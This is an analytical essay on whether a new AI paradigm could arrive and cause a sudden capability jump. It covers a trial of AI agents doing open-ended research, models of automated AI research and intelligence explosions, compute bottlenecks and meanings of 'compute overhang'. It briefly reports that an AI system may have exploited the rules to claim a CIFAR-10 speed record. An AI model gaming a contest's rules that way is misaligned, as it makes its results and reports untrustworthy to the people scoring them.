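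Clark doubts that AI systems need radical ideas to automate their own development. He says most progress comes from scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train its own successor without human help, and 30% for 2027. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he thinks the current paradigm will have shown a basic flaw, and people will have to invent the way forward.

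His forecast could come true without bringing a new paradigm any closer, because the successor could simply be a better transformer.

### What happened when agents got an open question

AI agents have beaten human experts at some research tasks that are scored automatically, such as speeding up the training of models about as capable as GPT-2. Their work on open questions is harder to evaluate because someone has to judge the answer. Some groups have submitted AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers which ones they were. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. But peer review in AI is very inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

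Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better judges. They gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One paper was about the "personas" that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can detect that new data differ from what it has seen before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPU time, web access and $3,000 of credit for using the model.

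The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, rented and repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents seem to have had more trouble testing and pursuing ideas than coming up with them. Originality scored 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 out of 4 for the other, and no other criterion scored higher in either review. Both graders said the agents' starting hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches. But each agent first tested its most ambitious idea on a small or artificial dataset, saw no effect and moved on to something weaker. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, although each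 finished with more than half of its model credit unspent.

Criticism didn't help much. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, rejected every draft in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats until the papers were honest but contained hardly any claims.

An agent that behaves like this would be bad at finding the next transformer. The transformer's advantage was small at low compute, so a quick test on a small dataset could easily have shown no benefit, and the agent would have written up the negative result. Human researchers make this mistake too, but some keep working on a favorite idea despite poor early results, and a field of thousands needs only a few people like that.

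Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the result isn't specific to one model. But Opus 4.8 already has successors, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test one, Opus 5, on a larger set of papers. Giving up early and leaving the budget unspent also look like problems that better training could correct.

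One way to correct them would be to reward agents for research that an AI reviewer rates highly. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, along with many minor ones. But both papers were bad, so the trial didn't test whether these reviewers can recognise a good one.

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

Mathematics offers some of the best evidence that AI systems can find things people have missed. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one without overlapping. Clark reports that mathematicians tried a Gemini-based system on around 700 of the problems left by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they found mildly interesting.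 He wonders whether mathematics and computer science are unusually well suited to AI.

That early count of Erdős solutions will soon be a poor guide to AI's mathematical ability. If AI systems go on to prove conjectures that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century, that would be good evidence that they can have original ideas, and it would count against Byrnes's view. It would be weaker evidence that they can find a new paradigm, because finding one also requires recognising the right idea when it comes up.

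Some mathematical results are cheap to check. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, or an arrangement of spheres by measuring the distances between them. If each attempt costs c to make and check and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. When c is a few cents, the search is affordable even if p is one in a million.

For architectures, c depends on how large a model must be before the difference shows. ASI-Arch's small trials took under six GPU-hours each. But suppose a new method's advantage becomes clear only at 10²⁴ FLOP. One such test would take about 700,000 GPU-hours on chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and testing a thousand candidates would occupy 100,000 of those chips for more than nine months. No company would do that for a thousand long shots, so a person or an AI has to choose which few to test. The agents in the trial by Kirgis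 and colleagues did worst at this kind of judgement.

Even in mathematics, scoring solutions takes human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the reward schemes that would steer the system towards valid solutions. Until then, the system could raise its score without solving the problem they cared about.

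Architecture search could recognize a new paradigm with less compute by scoring how fast a design improves as compute grows, rather than how good it is at one size. In the earlier example, the old method gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute and the new one gains 20. Two training runs, one with ten times the compute of the other, are enough to estimate each method's rate of gain. If chance typically moves each score by half a point, the error in that estimate is about √2 × 0.5, or 0.7 points. The difference between 10 and 20 would then be obvious even in tiny models, including models that still score worse than the baseline.

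This assumes that the scaling curve is straight from the start, and that the first crude version of a new method trains well enough to give meaningful scores. If both are true, an automated system could find a new paradigm without anything like human insight, by measuring the scaling slopes of thousands of unusual designs. It would still miss a method whose advantage appears only at larger sizes than it tests.

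## How much faster automated research could make the search

AI systems already do much of the work inside AI companies, but it is hard to tell how much this has sped up AI progress. The future speed-up depends on how much of the research they take over, what limits the rest, and whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

### What the companies report

Anthropic tracks the share of its research and development that its model Claude leads, meaning Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

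OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that they had to step in on over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. The 26% could be mostly work that was already quick. It could also include experiments that nobody would have bothered to run by hand, which raise Claude's share without saving anyone time.

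Most estimates of the speedup come from asking people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Anthropic staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold in the spring of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, gave lower figures of between 1.4-fold and twofold. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

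Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Research judgment matters more for finding a new paradigm than the amount of code Claude writes, because the agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues failed mainly at deciding what to pursue. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a direction for months of work.

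### What public records show

If AI were making research much faster, public records for efficient algorithms should be falling faster too. METR's note of 14 August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, found no clear acceleration in seven series that track improvements to algorithms. It did find a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had disclosed 39 in 2026 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. METR also found that mathematics had probably accelerated.

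| Series | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT (time to train a small language model) | regular since September 2025 | five contributions, a small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 (time to train an image classifier) | record cut by about 23% | the newest accepted record |
| Stockfish (a chess program) | about 50 rating points a year since 2013 | one 0.6% speed-up |
| Gurobi (software for optimisation problems) | yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 | none |
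| MIPLIB (a library of optimisation problems) | largest waves in 2019 and 2020 | none stated |
| Hutter Prize (compressing Wikipedia text) | no new record since October 2023 | none |
| Matrix multiplication (best proved limit on the work needed) | tiny improvements since 2010 | none |

The two series on training neural networks are the most relevant. In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a language model to a fixed quality in the least time on fixed hardware. Counting from GPT-2 in 2019, the time has fallen about 700-fold. Contestants made little progress from January to August 2025, then set new records steadily. Uncredited AI help may have contributed to some of those records, so the series doesn't rule out a modest acceleration.

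The aim of the CIFAR-10 contest is to reach 94% accuracy on a standard set of small images as fast as possible using one GPU. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record from 2.59 seconds to about 2. Someone has since claimed 1.828 seconds with another AI system, but the organisers haven't accepted the result, and the system may have exploited the rules. Neither gain is unusually large for this contest.

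These series only cover public work. METR acknowledges that AI companies may be finding more efficient algorithms at an increasing rate and keeping them secret. Anthropic has also restricted how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 can help with developing frontier LLMs, which would hold back outside researchers in particular. The lack of change is also weak evidence in areas where there may not have been much spending on AI. Companies have spent a lot on finding vulnerabilities, which may explain part of the contrast.

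### Gains that come once per model

The contests also show a pattern in which AI agents make quick gains and then slow down. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that quickly picks all the apples within its reach, while human pickers work more slowly but can get to apples the robot can't. A new model is like a taller robot, so it brings another burst of easy gains before progress slows again.

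In the nanoGPT contest, a human-invented optimiser called Muon cut training time by 21%. Two of the AI contributions each cut it by about 1%, one by replacing slow loops with faster library calls and the other by combining two operations on the chip.

METR also estimated that human contributors to nanoGPT cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents' first gains cost less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. One agent may therefore match one person even though a hundred agents fall far short of a hundred people. The curve for agents comes from a single run, so exactly where they stall is uncertain.

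One-off gains can still raise the average pace. Suppose each new model finds a 10% efficiency gain that people would have missed, and four models arrive each year. Together, these gains multiply efficiency by 1.1⁴, or about 1.46. Combined with the usual threefold yearly improvement, efficiency rises about 4.4-fold a year, which is about a third faster on a logarithmic scale. The pace then stays at that level unless new models come more often or each finds more than the last.

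### The work that automation leaves over

A research project also contains work that AI doesn't speed up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) says that how much AI accelerates a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

In the strictest case, the project can't finish until every task is done, and nothing can substitute for the slow ones. Suppose the project used to take one year, and AI does a share s of that work k times as fast. The automated part now takes s/k years and the rest still takes 1 − s, so

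speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half of a one-year project ten times as fast as people would, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only double the speed, because people would still need half a year for their half.

The Lindy estimate gives a nine-year median wait for a shift as big as the transformer. The last column of the table below divides that wait by the research speed-up, assuming the nine years are years of research at the present pace.

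| Share of work automated (s) | Speed at that work (k) | Overall speed-up | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 1.3 | 6.9 years |
| 50% | 10 | 1.8 | 5 years |
| 50% | unlimited | 2 | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 1.7 years |
| 90% | unlimited | 10 | 11 months |

The first row uses Anthropic's 26%, although that figure isn't really a share of research time. All the rows assume that AI speeds up the search for new paradigms as much as it speeds up everything else.

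Large gains come only when very little is left for people to do. Going from 50% to 90% automation matters far more than making the AI infinitely fast at 50%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model in which better technology has two separate effects. It provides more AI research labour per unit of compute, which raises k in the formula above, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, which raises s. Raising k soon stops helping, but raising s also raises the maximum speed-up, which is 1/(1 − s).

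The formula also works with shares of cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. If AI made the researchers four times as productive and the rest of the cost stayed the same, the company would get only about 1.3 times as much research for its money. Much of the remaining cost is compute, which AI labour may or may not be able to replace.

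### When the researchers are software

The discussion so far assumes a fixed automated workforce. If AI systems did all the research, every improvement in AI would also improve or enlarge the workforce that looks for the next one. Chan and colleagues work out the consequences using a model that economists developed for innovation in general.

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labour. Then

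dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour. If λ is below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

After full automation, E grows in proportion to A. Doubling the efficiency of running AI systems doubles the number of researchers, and the model assumes that doubling the efficiency of training, which makes each researcher better, is worth as much. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

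dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves.

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with the recent pace of software progress, and nine doublings take

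4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation assumes that research starts at today's pace when it is fully automated, but automation could make it much faster immediately. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day. If expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's, that is enough to do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise predicts a much faster pace soon after full automation, even before any feedback speeds it up further.

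### How much to trust the seventeen months

The estimates of r are very uncertain. The central values for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals (ranges with a 90% probability of containing the true value) are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Even within the third interval, the timing varies widely. With β kept at 1.01, progress becomes ten times faster after about seven years at the lowest r and after about five months at the highest.

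The λ value of 1.40 is also odd, because economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and progress would not accelerate. If λ were 1 but r stayed at about 1.4, the tenfold point would come after 23 months. The ratio r matters most, but the timing depends on both λ and β.

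Chan and colleagues give several reasons why r may be too high. The data come from a period when companies were also buying much more compute, so some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on larger training runs. With hardware fixed, improvements that help mainly at large scale, as the transformer did, would be less useful. It is also unclear how much a gain in training efficiency, which the estimates measure, adds to a research workforce.

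Ho and Whitfill measured the workforce by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which could make their estimate of r too high or too low. Omitting other factors probably makes it too low. These include improvements made after the main training and the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones can't.

The model may also be inaccurate for very large workforces. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual assumption that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. With 20 million researchers, many would have to wait for one another's results. The article still concludes that automated research would probably produce an explosion, but it argues that forecasts of the timing leave out something important.

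*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also focuses on waiting for results. If the 76% pattern continued for ever, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Ord explains one reason why this couldn't happen. An AI system has to exist before it can work on its successor, so progress comes in steps, and each step takes some time, which he calls the generation time. However large the gain in each step, quality can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly to zero.

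Training time changes the result of Chan and colleagues' calculation well before it reaches infinity. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a major training run can take three months or more. If the workforce improves only once every three months, when a new model is ready, and the other numbers stay the same, progress becomes ten times faster after roughly 21 to 27 months. The range depends on how far the improvements within one generation build on each other. Developers might shorten the wait by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, but nobody knows how far that can go.

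Ord doesn't find the limit reassuring. Even if automation made AI research ten times faster and the pace then stopped increasing, a decade of ordinary progress would fit into a year.

### Whether compute holds research back

The growth model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Adding millions of automated researchers would help much less if they all had to queue for the same chips.

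Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate how far research labour can replace compute. They use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company can swap one input for another. If the elasticity is above 1, more careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the condition for accelerating progress is still that λ is greater than β. If it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however much labour is available. Acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

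The evidence comes from four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, compute per employee should rise by a larger factor than the ratio of wages to compute prices. It did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

That calculation counts all research compute alike. But as the best models get larger, a realistic experiment needs more compute too. In their other calculation, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the best models each company had the compute to run. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically no different from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit, because they make the best models more efficient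 in the same proportion as the experiments that have to keep up with them.

There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for it, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity if it stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over time would, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could badly distort the result for large experiments. The other result fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

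If a new paradigm's advantage appears only near the size of the best models, the calculation with large experiments is the better guide. Extra researchers would then mostly lengthen the list of ideas waiting to be tested. AI systems could still help by learning to predict large-scale results from small experiments, which would reduce the compute needed to test each idea.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

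Full automation hasn't happened, so the loop currently runs through people who use AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and multiply three quantities to test for it:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

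They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take both to be threefold a year, so the return is 1. They estimate the last factor at 6.5 from the relation between scores and training compute, so adding one point requires efficiency to rise by about 1/6.5, or 15%. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each additional point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

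To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no boost at the start of this period and a fourfold boost at the end, as the staff claim. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point added about 9%. That is below 15%, and it would be lower still with a smaller, more realistic boost. The loop already adds to progress, but on these numbers the acceleration would die out if companies stopped adding staff and hardware.

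The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of training, grows tenfold a year. Putting that into their formula raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%. A fourfold boost would then be enough, but a twofold boost, at about 4% a point, would still fall short. However, OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to AI coding work grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies a lower return and a higher threshold.

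The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI probably became more useful with each model, so the latest figure could be higher. Ord's results also show that a single measurement can't establish whether an explosion is under way, because the feedback loop can later strengthen or die out. He would treat a reading below the threshold as some evidence against an explosion, but would also track how the reading changes and how short the generation time can become.

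Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts as well as steady change. Suppose training spends equal compute on two processes and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency at most doubles, and further progress depends on the other process. They suspect that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as in designing architectures.

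### Steady gains and rare discoveries

All of these models describe steady improvement in efficiency, while a new paradigm might come from a single discovery. Applying the models to such a discovery requires assuming that its chance depends on how much research gets done, and that the search for it speeds up along with other AI research.

Under that assumption, Chan and colleagues' numbers can be combined with the Lindy estimate. In the 17 months before progress becomes ten times faster, AI software doubles in quality about 8.5 times, which is a little over three years of progress at today's pace. With nine years since the transformer, the Lindy formula gives a 26% chance of a shift as big as the transformer during those 17 months, compared with 14% at today's pace. If the tenfold pace lasted another year, the chance over the whole period would rise to 59%, compared with 21%. So an intelligence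 explosion might be well under way before a new paradigm became more likely than not.

The assumption could easily be wrong. Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025) compares innovation to a search for high ground that nobody can see. If heights are random, the height of one place doesn't help predict the next, so progress depends only on how many places people can test, and AI doesn't help at all. If the landscape has some structure, AI could help a great deal by using past results to work out where to look. Architectures that resemble the transformer clearly have such a structure, since small changes usually have small effects. It is unknown whether this structure extends to very different learning methods, and there are few past paradigms to learn from.

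Data on steady progress can't settle how much faster automated research could find a new paradigm. Any estimate of algorithmic progress that covers 2017 spreads the transformer's contribution along a smooth curve, as though it had arrived gradually. The resulting r measures how progress responded to research effort on average, not how many researchers, or which kind, it took to find the transformer. The estimate of β has a similar weakness, because ideas for improving one method get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, but a new method would bring many easy improvements of its own.

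Cunningham and colleagues think automated researchers may be good at improving benchmark scores but remain worse at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. They also allow that a system trying only to raise its scores could come across a much more efficient way to learn.

Rapid progress on transformers could also make the search for alternatives more efficient, but only in part. More efficient ways to run LLMs would allow more automated researchers to think of designs and write code. Testing those designs would benefit less, because many of the improvements, such as chip programs written for the transformer's operations, wouldn't carry over to a method that works differently.

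## What a compute overhang is

A better learning method could cause a capability jump only after somebody trained a large model with it. For the transformer, this took years, partly because most of the hardware did not exist yet. In a compute overhang, the hardware would already exist when the method was found.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than LLMs. Around 2010, several well-known forecasts of human-level AI relied on the falling price of computer chips. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) summarise the reasoning: computers will cheaply exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, the software will probably follow within another two decades, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. They then ask what would happen if the software took much longer.

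Sandberg explained their answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, and further progress will have to wait for more chips. If software is the bottleneck, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the right program. When they find it, they will have far more hardware than one AI needs, which Sandberg calls a "hardware overhang".

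Suppose the program arrives 20 years after the first affordable hardware, and the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every two years. A budget that could have run one AI at the start of that period could run about 1,000 by the end. Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough would lead to gradual change and a late one to sudden change. He found it hard to make a coherent case for a late breakthrough leading to gradual change.

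Salamon (2011) pointed out that spare hardware could also be used to run an AI faster, because software, unlike a brain, can be moved to a faster machine. She and Luke Muehlhauser developed the argument in 2012. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes a "computing overhang" in which digital minds quickly outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the idea to argue that a human-level AI might soon become superhuman.

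The hardware did accumulate, mostly because LLMs became useful enough for companies to keep buying it. These writers had instead imagined chips improving while AI research was stuck. LLMs may turn out to be far from the best method, and their successor could use the data centres built for them.

### Four meanings of one term

Researchers now use the term for several different things. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, an online post, reports that when its writer asked some friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless because the hardware needed depends on the algorithm, and a good enough algorithm would need very little.

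For the argument about jumps, the algorithm is a new one that somebody has just found. Let H be the compute available for one training run. Suppose the new method, trained with H, reaches performance p, and the present method would need C(p) to get there. Then

overhang = C(p) / H

If a company can spend 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a new method, and the present method would need 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to match the result, the overhang is a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude. This ratio quantifies the definition in LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, which also concerns new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently.

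In policy debates, an overhang usually means room to scale up quickly after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* proposes measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. If a government capped the size of training runs for two years while the stock of chips doubled every seven months, companies would end the pause with about 11 times as much hardware. They could use it to scale up training without a new algorithm. Whether they would also catch up in capability depends on how much they would have learned from the intermediate models they skipped.

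The term can also mean having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time the software exists, as AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it. Training a model takes far more chips than running it, so when training ends, the same chips can run a large number of copies, as *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* points out. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train but can run on eight. The same reader notes that the gap widens with model size, because a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

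The remaining meaning of "compute overhang" is money that could be spent on hardware but hasn't been. If a small team built a human-level AI cheaply, it could easily raise the money to buy much more hardware. This kind of overhang was large when AI was a small field, but now there is less hardware left to buy. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's production of memory chips in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Buying the remaining 31% would then increase AI's supply only 1.45-fold, and further growth would require new factories.

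A new AI paradigm would cause a jump in capability because its algorithms could use the compute overhang, the large stock of computing hardware that already exists. Running many copies of the new AI would then make the effects larger.

### Why busy chips don't rule it out

AI companies have no spare chips in 2026. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 and now doubles every seven months, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay from the spring of 2026. If both figures are right, growth was faster earlier, because doubling every seven months from January 2022 to May 2026 would give only about a 170-fold increase. If the pace has held since May, capacity will have doubled again by December 2026.

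Demand has grown faster still, mainly because of AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request. Anthropic and other providers have tightened their usage limits. Rents for H100 chips used to fall as the chips aged, but have risen steeply even for four-year-old ones. The head of Google AI Studio guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated says Google AI Studio lead*. This can't have been true for long, since even 1% a day compounds to almost 38-fold in a year, but it gives an idea of how severe the shortage seemed.

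This seems to leave no room for an overhang. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, raised an early version of this objection, arguing that if hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will already be using a lot of it before they reach human-level AI, so they won't have a large reserve left when they get there.

The prediction was right, but it doesn't affect the overhang for a new algorithm. The formula compares what the same hardware can do with two different algorithms, so it doesn't depend on how many chips are idle. If half of a company's chips were idle, switching them on would only double its compute. An algorithm that needed a hundredth of the compute would have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in hardware, even if every chip were already in use.

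A chip shortage also makes such an algorithm more valuable, because a company that can't buy enough chips has more reason to get more out of each one. But the shortage also makes experiments more expensive, since a chip being used to test an unproven method can't serve paying customers.

### From a small success to a full-sized model

The transformer shows how long it can take to scale up a method when the hardware isn't available yet. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, estimates that training the larger of its models took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI published no figure for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If 10,000 GPUs trained it for three months, each sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total was about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On those assumptions, training compute grew roughly 400,000-fold in under six years, or about ninefold a year.

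The original transformer needed only eight GPUs, so its first successors could be much larger without anyone building a data centre. Later models needed new data centres, and the companies had to raise the money for them first.

A method discovered now would start from a better position. Suppose its developers prove that it works at 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took, and want to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a little above Greenblatt's guess for Mythos. They need 5,000 times as much compute. If they had to build up their hardware at fivefold a year, this would take

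ln(5,000) / ln(5) ≈ 5.3 years

Fivefold annual growth is a fairly high estimate. Greenblatt guesses that the largest training runs have grown only a little over threefold a year since GPT-3. At that rate, the same increase would take more than seven years.

If the cluster already exists, the developers only have to wait for the training. The table assumes 200,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It includes intermediate runs because few companies would risk a 5,000-fold increase in a single step.

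| Size of training run | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 35 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 14 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 72 days |

The three smaller runs take 16 days in total. If the developers also spent a month after each one studying the results and fixing problems, the whole scale-up would take about six months.

The month is a guess, and it could easily be too short. As AI Impacts notes, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Transformer developers had years to learn how to keep large runs stable. A new method might fail in unfamiliar ways when scaled up. In the *RoboJEPA* experiments, for example, the larger JEPA predictors collapsed. More hardware doesn't help much with a problem nobody understands yet, though automated researchers might.

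### What would slow the switch

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that any leading company "willing to bet on" a new paradigm could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. A company that moved much of its hardware to an unproven method would lose revenue and might lose customers to a rival. Anthropic's attempts to free up computing capacity have accidentally made its coding tool, Claude Code, worse on at least three occasions, once for over a month.

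A company could avoid most of this by using new chips. If its stock of chips doubles every seven months, about a quarter of the chips it owns three months from now will be new. It could give all of those to the new method without cutting its present service, though it would have to stop expanding that service while demand kept rising. It could also take compute from its own experiments on LLMs, which may use far more than its final training runs.

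Hardware can also move between companies. Elon Musk's xAI built a giant data centre, Colossus 1, but had so little use for it by the spring of 2026 that it was handing it to Anthropic. A small company with a very good method could perhaps rent or buy access to a cluster like this. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, it is at least as likely that OpenAI and Anthropic would adopt a start-up's new approach themselves. They already have the hardware, so they could use the method as soon as they understood it.

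It is harder to say whether the chips would suit the new method. Until a few years ago, GPUs were mainly used for video games. Companies could repurpose them for LLMs because both involve huge numbers of simple calculations. Chip designers have since adapted GPUs to deep learning, and they are especially fast at multiplying large matrices. A new method that relied on the same operation would run well immediately. For example, existing chips have no trouble running the Mamba-2 layers in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which depart from the transformer design.

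A method that works in many small steps, each waiting for the one before, would leave most of the chip idle. If the present method uses 40% of a chip's peak speed and the new one uses 4%, a hundredfold reduction in operations reduces chip time only tenfold. Programmers could recover some of the lost speed with better low-level software, which AI systems are already good at writing. But existing data centres would be of little use if the method needed a different kind of chip, as Byrnes's unknown cortical algorithm might.

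Data could also be a problem. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 41 trillion tokens. That is 70 times as many as for the run at 10²³ FLOP, and more than the 20 to 30 trillion tokens in LeCun's estimate of all public text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028.

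A new method might need much less data than the rule implies, since people learn from far less text than LLMs do. If it learned from text and code, the leading companies could use data they already have. But world models often need recordings of actions together with their results, and nobody has gathered these on the scale of the internet. Some methods could generate their own training data by attempting tasks and checking the answers. Chan and colleagues expect this to work well for AI research, where an agent can test a change quickly, but less well in fields such as biology, where real-world feedback is slow and expensive.

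Customer demand would probably delay the switch by months. A lack of suitable data could delay it longer, and unsuitable chips could delay it by years, in which case there would be little overhang.

### How many automated researchers the hardware could run

The hardware used to train a model can also run it afterward, and the number of copies it can run determines how much work those copies can do together. devrandom (2024) claims in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that if an LLM-like method reaches human-level AI, the hardware that trained it will be able to run millions of copies at once.

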